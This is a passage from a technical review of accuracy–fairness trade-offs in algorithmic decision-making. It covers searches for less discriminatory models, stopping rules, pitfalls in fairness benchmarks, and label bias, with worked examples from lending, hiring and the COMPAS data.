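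The map starts from the perfect classifier, whose selection gap equals the gap in base rates. If group A has the higher base rate, two changes narrow the gap. Rejecting a qualified member of A lowers utility by $1/N_+$ and narrows the gap by $1/N_A$. Selecting an unqualified member of group B lowers utility by $\lambda/N_-$ and narrows the gap by $1/N_B$. Here $N_+$ and $N_-$ count the people with and without the outcome, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ the groups. The firm uses whichever change is cheaper, so the frontier is a straight line that reaches zero disparity at

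$$U^*=1-\min\left[\frac{N_A}{N_+},\ \frac{\lambda N_B}{N_-}\right](b_A-b_B),$$

where $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the base rates. A model has a zero-disparity alternative of at least equal utility exactly when its own utility is no higher than $U^*$.

In the invented population of 2,000, ranking models by utility is the same as ranking them by accuracy when $\lambda=1.5$. Then $U^*$ is 0.75, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. At 95% accuracy, the smallest possible gap is 10 points.

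Laufer and colleagues conclude that the limit applies only at accuracies that firms rarely reach, so unequal base rates alone do not prove that a disparity was necessary. This is correct but does not help a plaintiff much, because the map assumes that the decision-maker can see everyone's outcome. The first invented classifier is 80% accurate, well below the limit, yet an agency that knew only its decisions and each person's group would reduce its accuracy to 76.4% by closing the selection gap. A firm's stronger defence is that its features permit no better model, and the map cannot show whether that is true.

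### Why the search is hard in theory

Finding the least discriminatory rule can be difficult even for a firm that knows every applicant's true probability of the outcome. A deterministic rule must select either everyone with a given record or no one. Selecting everyone with that record changes utility and the gap by fixed amounts, so the firm must find a set of records whose effects on the gap cancel out while utility stays high enough.

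Laufer and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows one. They show that it contains the *subset-sum problem*, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to zero. Take the list 5, 3, −8 and −1:

1. Turn each positive number into a record shared by twice that many qualified people in group A, here 10 and 6. Do the same in group B for the negative numbers, giving 16 and 2.
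2. Add one more qualified person to group A with a unique record, and suppose the firm's current rule selects only that person.
3. Add unqualified people who share another record, so that the groups are equal in size and selecting these people would always lower utility too far.

The current rule selects one more person from A than from B. Each of the other records adds an even number of people from one group, so the only way to narrow the gap is to select equal numbers from both groups. Doing so requires numbers on the list that sum to zero, in this case 5, 3 and −8.

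The difficulty comes from records that many people share. Dai and colleagues could easily solve a similar problem for selection rates because their models decide about each person separately. The difficulty also disappears if the firm may use a lottery for one or two kinds of record, since the search then becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

Laufer and colleagues think the hardness rarely matters because a firm can efficiently find a rule that is nearly the best. They define "nearly" as a ratio between disparities, which cannot work in general. In the construction above, the only improvement reduces the gap to exactly zero, which is better by any ratio, so a fast method would have to find it and would thereby solve the subset-sum problem. A margin in percentage points does work, because the firm can round each record's effect on the gap and then build up combinations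 one record at a time. Computational hardness is therefore a weak excuse if a court ignores differences of a tenth of a point. A larger difficulty for a real firm is that it has only a sample of applicants and must estimate the probabilities.

### Retraining with random variation

The simplest search repeats ordinary training. Laufer and colleagues split their data into three parts and trained each new model on a fresh random sample of the first part or, for random forests, with a different random seed. Out of 100 models, they chose the one with the smallest selection gap on the second part and measured it on the third. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100:

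| Data and model | Change in selection gap, in points | Change in utility, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Adult, random forest, new samples | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| German Credit, four searches | −1.4 to +0.2 | −0.6 to +0.3 |

All four reductions on the Adult data were statistically significant, but none of the changes on German Credit were. Random forests improved on both measures but narrowed the gap by at most one point. The larger reductions came with lower average utility, although the decision tree's loss was not significant. The significance tests relied on repeated searches within one pool of models and one split of the data, so they do not show how the results would vary with a different sample of people.

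Hays and colleagues retrained models on a larger scale, using the Adult data, employment records from Alabama and mortgage applications from New York. For each of 45 samples of 3,000 people, they trained 5,000 models of each type. They measured the disparity between white and non-white people in the full dataset. In almost every combination of data and method, the best and worst models differed in accuracy by less than 5%, whereas disparity often varied by about 20%.

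Those extremes exaggerate what a search can achieve. The standard deviation of the gap was only 1 to 2 points in eight of the nine combinations. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the smallest gap among 60 models would be about 2.3 standard deviations below the average. For logistic regression on the Adult data, that would narrow a gap of 9.8 points to about 7.5. Random forests on the mortgage data were the exception, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, but the model with the smallest gap there could be about 5% less accurate, the largest potential loss among the nine combinations.

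### Other ways to search

A developer can also compare different types of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *horizontal* search and recommends it as a first step that needs few resources, before a *vertical* search within one type. The paper compares five types on 2021 US mortgage records. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white applicants ranged from 4 percentage points for a nearest-neighbour model to 43 for a random forest. But the random forest had the smallest gap in precision, at 3 points compared with at least 14 for the others, so the ranking depended on the fairness criterion.

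Samad and colleagues then simulated a lender with $1 billion to lend and plotted the expected value of its loans against the denial rate for Black applicants. The random forest without race as a feature produced the highest expected value but had a high denial rate. A simple probabilistic model called naive Bayes, with race as a feature, had the lowest denial rate, so a lender choosing it over the random forest would give up some expected value. The simulation assumes that every approved loan was repaid and every denied one would have defaulted, so "accuracy" means agreement with past lending decisions.

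The results of Hays and colleagues provide better evidence for comparing types. The table shows the average selection gap in points, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Adult | Alabama employment | New York mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 (82.4%) | 7.3 (78.0%) | 30.0 (73.4%) |
| Random forest | 6.0 (81.8%) | 3.2 (81.0%) | 19.2 (74.8%) |
| Boosted trees | 10.9 (82.1%) | 6.3 (80.8%) | 19.4 (78.0%) |
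| Logistic regression with a gap limit | 10.0 (82.4%) | 6.9 (77.9%) | 24.1 (73.3%) |
| Random forest with a gap limit | 6.6 (81.9%) | 2.9 (81.2%) | 16.4 (75.1%) |
| Boosted trees with a gap limit | 9.6 (82.1%) | 4.0 (80.7%) | 17.7 (78.0%) |

On the mortgage data, switching from logistic regression to boosted trees narrowed the gap by nearly 11 points and raised accuracy by almost 5. Retraining a logistic regression, however many times, probably would not do as well.

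The bottom three rows show direct optimization with group data. Hays and colleagues used Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that adds a fairness constraint to an ordinary training method. These methods typically train a model, measure the gap, and, if the gap is too wide, increase the penalty on it and train again. The developer needs group data during training, but the finished model may not need it.

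The limit was a gap of 20 points. Most of the models already met it, so it made little difference on the Adult data. Logistic regression on the mortgage data started well above the limit. Its average gap fell by about 6 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but stayed over the limit.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) take a third approach in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, they use integer programming to find the linear model with the smallest disparity on a fixed dataset, while limiting both the false positive and the false negative rate. In outline, such a program has a weight for each feature and a variable $z_i$ for each applicant:

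$$z_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the weighted sum of applicant } i\text{'s features reaches the cut-off}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The solver finds the weights that minimize the difference between the groups' average $z_i$ without exceeding the error limits. It divides the possible solutions into branches and discards any branch that cannot beat the best model found so far. When no branches remain, it has either found the fairest linear model within the limits or proved that no linear model meets them. Retraining cannot provide such a proof. However, the proof covers only linear models and the people in the dataset, and large problems can take a very long time to solve.

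Black and colleagues describe searches that change more of the development process. For example, the US tax agency reduced a disparity in audits, without new data, by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a taxpayer had cheated.

### When to stop

A developer can always train one more model in search of a smaller disparity. In work first released in December 2025, Hays and colleagues developed a rule for when to stop that also produces evidence for a court or regulator. The developer first decides how much a smaller disparity is worth. If each retraining costs \$1,000 and the developer values a one-point reduction at \$10,000, it should stop once the next model would reduce the disparity by less than 0.1 points on average.

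That expected gain is the probability that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The improvement cannot exceed the current best gap, $u$, because a gap cannot fall below zero. For the probability, Hays and colleagues prove an upper bound after $t$ models:

$$\bar p_t=1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}\quad\text{for } t\ge 2,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails at any point. The developer trains a model, updates $u$ and $\bar p_t$, and stops when $u\,\bar p_t$ drops below the chosen limit.

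On average, the 101st model has about a 1% chance of beating the first 100. With $\delta$ at 5%, the upper bound on that chance is 7.4%, because it must hold at every stage of the search and allow for an unlucky run. If the best gap so far is 10 points, the developer can certify only that another model would reduce it by at most 0.74 points on average. Certifying a limit of 0.1 points would take nearly 1,000 models.

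In the experiments, the true gain from one more model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. Hays and colleagues report that the rule generally stopped tens of models later than ideal, and later still for logistic regression and for all methods on the mortgage data. The delay hardly mattered because each model cost about \$0.00004 to train. A large lender would pay far more per model, but its models would probably vary less because it has more data. The certificate covers only the procedure that the company repeated, so it does not rule out a better model of another type or with other features.

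The guarantee held well when the researchers gave the rule each model's exact disparity. When the rule used disparities estimated from test data, as it would in practice, the bound failed in 16% to 38% of searches on the Alabama data and in up to 48% with Fairlearn, although it should have failed in at most 5%. On the mortgage data it almost never failed.

The proof for estimated disparities needs an extra assumption, that the amount by which chance makes the best model look better than it is does not shrink as the search continues. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their simulation and expect the assumption to hold in real use. But the inequality in their printed formula is the reverse of what the proof needs, and they describe checking that reversed version, so the check does not support their expectation.

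### Gains that vanish on new data

A model's unusually small measured gap may be partly due to chance. Suppose 100 retrained models all have a true gap of 10 points, and a developer tests them on 500 people from each group. If any two models give different decisions for 10% of people, the measured gaps will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the smallest will typically be about 6.5 points. Choosing that model will seem to remove about a third of the disparity, but its gap among new applicants will still be about 10 points.

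In experiments by Laufer and colleagues on the Adult data, the decision tree they chose from 100 candidates also had the smallest gap on the final test data 73% of the time. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, this happened between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, about as often as with a random choice. An honest search can therefore reject models that later turn out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues advise against penalizing firms for this.

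Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use the term *D-hacking* for exploiting such chance differences. If a regulator asks only for a reduction in disparity on the training data, a company can try many models and report the one that looks best, even if its advantage will not last. Laufer and colleagues point out that plaintiffs can do the same by searching for a model that happens to have a smaller gap on the post-deployment data.

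Black and colleagues recommend choosing the model whose disparity stays low on data withheld from development. That helps, but if a developer uses the withheld data to choose among 100 models, the chosen model's measured disparity on that data is also biased low. An unbiased estimate requires a third set of data, used in neither development nor selection, like the one Laufer and colleagues set aside. After deployment, the company can check the selection gap on new applicants once it has made enough decisions, but it may wait years to learn whether the model is as accurate as it expected.

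## What benchmark comparisons show, and why they disagree

Benchmark studies measure how much accuracy fairness methods usually lose across many datasets, not how much a lender would lose on its own prediction problem. The reported losses range from zero to almost 16 percentage points. Some of this variation reflects real differences between datasets, since the outcome is more strongly associated with group membership in some than in others. Much of the rest comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

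### How a study traces the frontier

Most benchmark studies follow the same steps:

1. Choose the datasets, the outcome to predict and the groups to compare, and hold back some records for testing.
2. Train ordinary models as a baseline.
3. Apply a fairness method. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, sort methods by when they act. *Pre-processing* changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. *In-processing* adds a fairness constraint or penalty to the training itself. *Post-processing* adjusts a finished model's outputs, for example with group-specific thresholds.
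4. Repeat at several strengths and plot each model's accuracy against its disparity on the test records. The models that no other model beats on both measures form the estimated frontier.

Narla (2026) summarizes the older comparisons in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. In 2019 Friedler and colleagues compared several methods on standard datasets and found that the results depended on how they split the data into training and test sets. In 2023 Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit.

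Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Bias Begins with Data*. They assembled 44 tabular datasets, called FairGround, and combined them with different group attributes to make 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression on each case, with five random splits, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was best in every case. Many interventions changed the accuracy and fairness measures by 0.01 or less. Among those with a larger effect, better fairness usually came with worse predictions. An average over all the cases would therefore make the loss of accuracy from improving fairness look small, since a method that changes hardly any decisions loses hardly any accuracy.

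### One method in eight evaluations

Narla's study, published in September 2026, holds the method constant and varies the data. It applies Fairlearn's group-specific thresholds to models with default settings. The table gives the widest gap in selection rates between any two groups, in percentage points, before and after the demographic parity constraint:

| Evaluation and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Accuracy lost, in points |
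|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 54.5 → 71.4 | 56.8 → 71.4 | 85.7 → 57.1 | 3.5 or less, with one slight gain |
| Folktables (census income), race | 30.1 → 34.8 | 29.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 37.3 | 3.5 or less |
| Bar exam, race, FairGround version | 32.9 → 1.0 | 33.6 → 1.2 | 34.2 → 1.4 | 1.0 to 15.9 |
| Bar exam, race, separate version | 32.9 → 1.1 | Not tested | 35.1 → 3.0 | Not measured |
| Medical expenditure survey (MEPS), race | 6.9 → 1.3 | 8.9 → 25.3 | 9.2 → 1.3 | 7.1 to 13.3 |
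| School maths results, sex | 21.2 → 1.0 | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.7 → 21.5 | 7.6 for both tree methods |
| Lending Club loans, income | 1.8 → 1.9 | Not tested | 2.4 → 1.8 | Not measured |
| Agricultural loans, business type | 0.5 → 1.6 | Not tested | 0.9 → 3.1 | Not measured |

In the FairGround version of the bar exam data, all three models cut the gap by 96% to 97%. Logistic regression lost 14.8 points of accuracy and boosted trees 15.9, but the random forest lost only 1.0.

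These losses are not the price of the constraint alone. The baseline models select people above a probability of one half, which suits plain accuracy. The constrained models use thresholds that maximize *balanced* accuracy, which gives people with the outcome and people without it equal total weight. If the base rate is $b$, selecting someone with probability $p$ raises balanced accuracy when

$$\frac{p}{b}>\frac{1-p}{1-b},\qquad\text{that is, when } p>b.$$

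Changing the objective would move the threshold from one half to the base rate even without a fairness constraint. In the Lending Club data, where 20% of borrowers default, the boosted-tree model went from predicting default for fewer than 4% of borrowers to about 40% in every income group. Narla acknowledges that the accuracy losses include the effect of changing the objective, but did not run the unconstrained model that would separate it from the effect of the fairness constraint.

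In the bar exam data, the change of objective probably accounts for most of the loss. The models' accuracy of 91% would be consistent with about nine in ten graduates passing. If that was the pass rate, predicting a pass for everyone would remove the gap and lower accuracy by only about one point. On COMPAS, where the base rate is close to one half, the two objectives lead to similar thresholds, and the losses were small.

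Narla presents the random forest's one-point loss as a counterexample to the idea that large fairness gains always require a large loss of accuracy. But the thresholds came from the training records, which the random forests classified almost perfectly in the school and medical data. When a model separates its training records this well, changing the objective makes little difference, so the small loss may be partly an artefact.

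The rising gaps on COMPAS and Folktables come from very small groups. The COMPAS test set contains seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Four of the six COMPAS figures in the table are exact multiples of one seventh, which is what comparing those seven people with that one person would produce. Among groups with at least 30 test records, the constraint narrowed the gap for all six models. With boosted trees, the gap fell from 36.1 to 20.0 points on COMPAS and from 30.2 to 7.8 on Folktables. The constraint had also widened the random forest's gaps in the school and medical data, but it narrowed them when Narla chose the thresholds on held-out records.

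Once the minimum group size was applied, the constraint narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a gap above 20 points. It widened the gap in three of the four that started below five points, so an organisation should measure its disparity before trying to correct it. Two of the eight evaluations use the same bar exam records, so the eight draw on seven sources.

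### Comparing methods on equal terms

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether elaborate fairness methods do better than group-specific thresholds. They trained 11,000 models on MEPS and on five US census tasks, such as predicting income or employment. Each census task had 0.6 to 2.3 million records. For every dataset, they combined four types of model with five fairness methods where possible, and tried 50 random settings for each combination.

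Cruz and Hardt identified two errors in earlier comparisons. Researchers often compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could perform better because its model was better to begin with. Researchers also required threshold adjustment to equalize error rates exactly, while allowing other methods to leave a gap. Cruz and Hardt instead set thresholds to keep the gap within any chosen tolerance. To put the underlying models on an equal footing, they used *unprocessing*, which takes a model trained with a fairness method and resets its thresholds for the highest accuracy, with no limit on disparity. This shows how accurate the model's scores are without the constraint.

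On every dataset, the researchers took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and applied group-specific thresholds to it. At every tolerance for disparity, the result matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Its advantage was these better scores, to which thresholds could be applied for any level of disparity.

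Hardt and colleagues had already proved that thresholds are close to optimal for equalized odds when the scores are close to Bayes-optimal. Models may come that close on large tabular datasets, but the margins were much wider on MEPS, which has only about 49,000 records. The finding also concerns only which method to use, and even the best available one can lose a lot of accuracy in meeting a fairness constraint.

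### Weak baselines

A constraint can look free when the fair model has had more tuning than the ordinary one. Suppose a lender has two groups of 5,000 applicants. A model with default settings classifies 8,000 of the 10,000 correctly. Tuning raises this to 8,400, but the selection gap stays at 12 points. Closing the gap means rejecting 600 applicants in one group, and each rejection loses half a correct decision on average:

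| Model | Correct decisions | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, no constraint | 8,000 | 12 points |
| Tuned, no constraint | 8,400 | 12 points |
| Tuned, demographic parity | 8,100 | 0 |

Tuning raised accuracy by four points and the fairness constraint lowered it by three, so a study that compares the last row with the first will report that fairness raised accuracy by one point. Unprocessing would reveal the loss from the constraint, because resetting the fair model's thresholds would restore the 8,400 correct decisions.

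Recent work on *tabular foundation models* shows the same effect in real data. These are neural networks trained on huge numbers of tables so that they can make predictions for a new table from a few labelled examples, without further training. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) trained a fair version on 300,000 synthetic tables, treating one column in each as the sensitive attribute. As in Zhao and Gordon's experiment, training penalized the network when its internal features revealed that attribute, and a weight set the strength of the penalty.

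They tested the model on 120 census tasks against an established foundation model, TabPFNv2.5, and standard methods with default settings:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Selection gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.801 | 12.1 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.760 | 11.6 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.733 | 10.7 |
| Fair model, low weight | 72.9% | 0.754 | 7.7 |
| Fair model, high weight | 68.8% | 0.731 | 5.9 |

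The fair model with a low weight is 4.1 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5 and 1.5 points less accurate than XGBoost, but about as accurate as logistic regression. The same model can therefore appear to lose substantial accuracy or none, depending on the baseline.

A baseline can also be too strong. Kenfack and colleagues built their model on a much simpler network than TabPFNv2.5, so part of the 4.1-point difference is unrelated to fairness. They also trained that simpler network without the fairness components. On ten tasks, its accuracy was very similar to that of the low-weight fair model, but its disparities were larger. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, and it suggests that moderately reducing disparity lost little accuracy in a network of that size. The same comparison has not been tested on a larger network.

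Better training or better data can improve accuracy and fairness at once. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared image models and found that well-tuned ordinary training often matched specialized fairness methods. Randomly altering the training images, a technique not designed for fairness, improved both measures on several datasets. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites other studies that improved both by collecting more data. Such gains show only that the original model was below the frontier.

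### Small test sets

Narla's school evaluation has 395 records. If a fifth of them were held out for testing, as in the COMPAS and Folktables evaluations, the test set has 79 pupils, and the reported 7.6-point loss in accuracy amounts to six more wrong predictions. If the constrained and unconstrained models gave different predictions for 20 pupils, a net difference of six or more would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

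In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) evaluated one model on two test splits of COMPAS and drew an accuracy-fairness frontier for each. For accuracies between 62% and 66%, one frontier looked worse than the other, although both came from the same model.

They therefore put confidence intervals around the frontier. One of their methods, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin for measured accuracy of

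$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test records and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error. At 95% confidence, the margin is 5.5 points with 600 records and 1 point with 20,000. The formula is cautious, and a comparison of two models on the same people is more precise because many of their errors coincide. Even so, a reported loss of one or two points on a few hundred people says little.

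The interval's upper limit is better supported than its lower limit. Test data from a trained model can support a firm upper limit on the lowest attainable disparity, because the model has already attained its combination of accuracy and disparity. No set of trained models can rule out a better one, so the lower limit depends on an estimate of how far the trained model is from the best possible model. Taufiq and colleagues base that estimate on a few additional models.

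They then checked existing methods on Adult, COMPAS, face images and online comments. For one adversarial method, 45% of results were worse than the attainable frontier by more than sampling error could explain, compared with 35% for a post-processing method and 3% for the best existing fairness method. The post-processing result does not contradict Cruz and Hardt, who used a different post-processing procedure, started from the most accurate of many models and tested only tabular data.

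Chance also affects which training records a model sees. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on resampled versions of each training set. For logistic regression on COMPAS, false positive rates for white and non-white defendants differed by 2.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A researcher who trains a single model could easily report a gap twice as large or none at all. Once Cooper and colleagues accounted for this variance, they found little disparity in most benchmarks, though Adult was one of two exceptions.

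Part of that finding rests on ensembles that abstain when their members disagree, so the reported gaps cover only the people who received a prediction. With random forests on COMPAS, the simpler version of the ensemble would make no prediction for almost half of the defendants. Even if the gap among the rest is small, the groups may not fare equally well overall.

### The criterion and the tolerance

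Whether a disparity appears can depend on the fairness criterion. Cooper and colleagues trained random forests on New York mortgage records and found that false negative rates for Hispanic and other applicants differed by only 0.7 percentage points. Hays and colleagues also used New York mortgage data, but they compared selection rates for white and non-white applicants and found average gaps of 16 to 30 points. Both results can be right because the studies compared different groups and used different criteria.

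Constraints also work better for some criteria than for others on the same data. In Narla's school evaluation, an equalized odds constraint cut the equalized odds gap for boosted trees by 64%, but a demographic parity constraint cut the selection gap by only 9%. For logistic regression on the medical data, the constraints cut these gaps by 12% and 81%, respectively. In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested 12 methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit and likewise found that the fairness measure strongly affects which trade-offs appear.

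Fairness constraints are easier to satisfy with fewer groups. In Cruz and Hardt's income data, the most accurate model had an equalized odds gap of 38 points across four racial groups, but only 16 points when they kept just the two largest. With two groups, the gap was below 10 points on the other four census tasks and below 1 point on two of them. A constraint on those two tasks barely reduces accuracy because the gap is already so small.

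The tolerance can determine which method appears better. In the earlier example of two equal-sized groups with error rates of 10% and 20%, exact equalized odds lowers accuracy from 85% to 80%. A tolerance of five points halves the loss, because the first group's error rates need to rise only to 15%. If a study held one method to exact equality and allowed another a five-point gap, their accuracies would differ by 2.5 points even if both methods used identical scores.

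### The accuracy measure

Kenfack and colleagues' fair model with a high weight is 4 points less accurate than logistic regression, but its AUC is only 0.002 lower. It ranks people about as well but makes more mistakes at the standard threshold. The ranking matters more for a programme that offers places to the highest scorers, though AUC covers the whole list and can hide poor performance at the top. For this reason, Rodolfa and colleagues measured precision among the people selected.

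The order can also reverse. On 12 tasks from outside the census survey, Kenfack and colleagues constrained XGBoost with a common in-processing method that randomly mixes the decisions of several models. Its AUC fell from 0.803 to about 0.70, while the low-weight fair model had an AUC of 0.803. The random mixture is designed to produce decisions that meet the constraint, which it can do without preserving a useful ranking. The performance lost to fairness therefore looks larger when this method is judged by AUC than when it is judged by accuracy.

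### Access to group membership

Cruz and Hardt's thresholds, like Narla's, can be used only where the decision-maker is allowed to act on group membership. The fair foundation model is given group membership in its labelled examples, but not for the people whose outcomes it predicts.

A rule without access to group membership loses more accuracy because it has to infer the group from other features. Simson and colleagues examined which dataset properties best predicted the equalized odds gap after each intervention. How well the other features predict group membership mattered for every method, while the difference in base rates between groups was critical for some methods and negligible for others.

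A decision can use group membership even when the model does not. Narla's two versions of the bar exam evaluation differ in whether the model takes race as an input, but both use race to set the thresholds. Their results were close, with boosted trees reaching a gap of 3.0 points in one version and 1.4 in the other.

### The same few datasets

Studies may agree because they use the same dataset and share its quirks. Simson and colleagues criticize the field's reliance on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, citing contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of problems with how its data were gathered, including the one Barenstein found. They also excluded German Credit, which is small, dates from 1973 to 1975 and has coding problems that make it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. Dai and colleagues' comparison of women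 and men in that dataset therefore relies on unreliable records of sex.

Newer collections are larger but not always more varied. Cruz and Hardt's five main tasks and the 120 tasks of Kenfack and colleagues all come from the 2018 American Community Survey. The 120 tasks combine five outcomes, three sensitive attributes and eight states, so they provide much less independent evidence than 120 unrelated tasks would. Tasks with the same name can also differ. The survey's income task is usually to predict whether someone earns over \$50,000, but Angelozzi and Arcolezi used Utah residents and a cut-off of \$38,000.

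Almost 60% of the FairGround datasets come from the United States. Simson and colleagues selected cases in which fairness methods perform as differently as possible, including one collection of five cases and another of 22, to get more information from fewer tests. A method that does well across a collection is less likely to have succeeded only because it suits one kind of data.

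## When the recorded outcomes or the features are at fault

Every accuracy figure so far compares predictions with recorded outcomes, and the records may be wrong. Courts want to predict crime, but their files contain arrests, which also depend on where police patrol. *Label bias* means that the recorded outcome, or label, is wrong more often for one group than for another. If researchers train and test a model on such records, the model is scored as accurate when it reproduces the errors, and a fairness constraint that corrects them appears to make the model less accurate.

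### How a constraint can raise true accuracy

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that requiring equal recall can recover the most accurate classifier from records that are biased against one group. Suppose a firm wants to hire people who will do a job well, and trains a model on the appraisals of 2,000 past employees in group A and 1,000 in group B. Half of each group had strong applications. In both groups, 80% of the people with strong applications did the job well, compared with 20% of those with weak ones. The most accurate rule is therefore to hire everyone with a strong application. But managers gave poor appraisals to half of the good performers in group B, whatever their applications looked like:

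| | People | Did the job well | Good appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong application | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Group A, weak application | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Group B, strong application | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Group B, weak application | 500 | 100 | 50 |

According to the appraisals, most people in group B with strong applications performed badly, so an unconstrained model hires nobody from group B. Its recall is 80% in group A and zero in group B. Hiring everyone with a strong application gives a recall of 80% in both groups even on the biased records, because the managers overlooked the same share of good performers among strong and weak applicants. The constraint lowers measured accuracy and raises true accuracy:

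| Rule | Correct according to appraisals | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint: strong applicants in A, nobody in B | 2,350 (78%) | 2,100 (70%) |
| Equal recall: strong applicants in both groups | 2,250 (75%) | 2,400 (80%) |

Many other rules also have equal recall. Blum and Stangl show that the one with the fewest errors on the records must be the truly best rule, selecting everyone or selecting nobody. Here the appraisals agree with these rules 2,250, 1,250 and 1,750 times. For mislabelling alone, the best rule beats selecting nobody if

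$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\big]>0,$$

where $r$ is group B's share of the population, $\eta$ is the share of people about whom the best rule is wrong, and $\nu$ is the share of group B's good performers whom the managers mislabel. The first term is what the firm would lose in group A by hiring nobody. When group B is at most a third of the population and $\eta$ is below a quarter, the constraint works for any degree of bias. With the error rates in the example, it fails if group B is more than three quarters of the population. The firm would then hire nobody from either group, and true accuracy would be lower than with no constraint.

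The right constraint depends on how the records went wrong. Good performers in group B might be missing from the files altogether, instead of having poor appraisals:

| Method | Good performers missing | Good performers mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Equal recall | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule |
| Equalized odds | Recovers it | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Recovers it |
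| Giving more weight to group B's recorded good performers | Recovers it | Recovers it |

Equalized odds fails under mislabelling because the overlooked good performers count as bad ones. Measured against the appraisals, the best rule has a false positive rate of 40% in group B and 20% in group A. Demographic parity still works here, although Blum and Stangl say it fails under both kinds of bias. Mislabelling removes nobody from the data, so the best rule still selects half of each group, and no other rule with equal selection rates agrees with the appraisals more often. If both kinds of bias occur together, only equal recall is reliable among these four methods.

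### When the gap is real

The proof assumes that the groups truly have the same base rate and are equally predictable, and that the bias affects group B's good performers at random. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to other data distributions and families of models, but still assumes that the most accurate classifier on unbiased data is fair.

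Suppose instead that the appraisals are correct and only a quarter of group B did the job well. The records and the constrained rule would be the same as before. The firm would hire 500 people from group B, of whom 300 would perform badly, and the fall in accuracy from 78% to 75% would be real. To tell this case from the first, the firm would need outside evidence, such as a second appraisal by assessors who do not know the employees' groups.

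The records might also be biased in the opposite direction. If managers gave good appraisals to half of the *poor* performers in group B, an unconstrained model would hire everyone in that group and be right about actual performance 70% of the time. Requiring equal recall would raise this to only 75%, because the firm would still hire half of group B's weak applicants. Requiring equal false positive rates would restore the full 80%. Choosing a constraint therefore requires knowing which errors the records tend to contain.

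In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested the argument by simulation. They treated the two-year reoffending records in the COMPAS data as the truth, removed some people so that the groups had equal base rates, and added label bias. They trained ordinary and fair models on the biased labels, using equal selection rates as the standard of fairness. The fairer models were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the original ones, by a margin that grew with the amount of bias.

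This result depends on the equal base rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the original gap in base rates in the COMPAS data, fairness lowered accuracy even on the original labels until they had added enough label bias, and only then did it help. They acknowledge that they come close to assuming their conclusion, since they presume that the truth is fair. The argument is not quite circular, because a model that makes random predictions is also fair, so fairness alone does not guarantee accuracy.

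They also simulated *selection bias*, in which the training data include too few positive cases from one group. Methods that equalized selection rates on this skewed sample overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A method that equalized the rates on a larger, representative, unlabeled sample avoided the problem. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these experiments and found that reweighting the training data dealt with selection bias but not label bias, so the success of reweighting in Blum and Stangl's model may not carry over to other settings.

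Few real datasets contain both a biased and an unbiased label for each person. *ABCFair* (2024) uses one such dataset, which covers school performance. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off when tested on those labels, but when they were tested on the unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness. The methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, though it comes from a single dataset.

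### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions, a problem known as *selective labels*. For example, no one can observe whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid or what detained defendants would have done if released.

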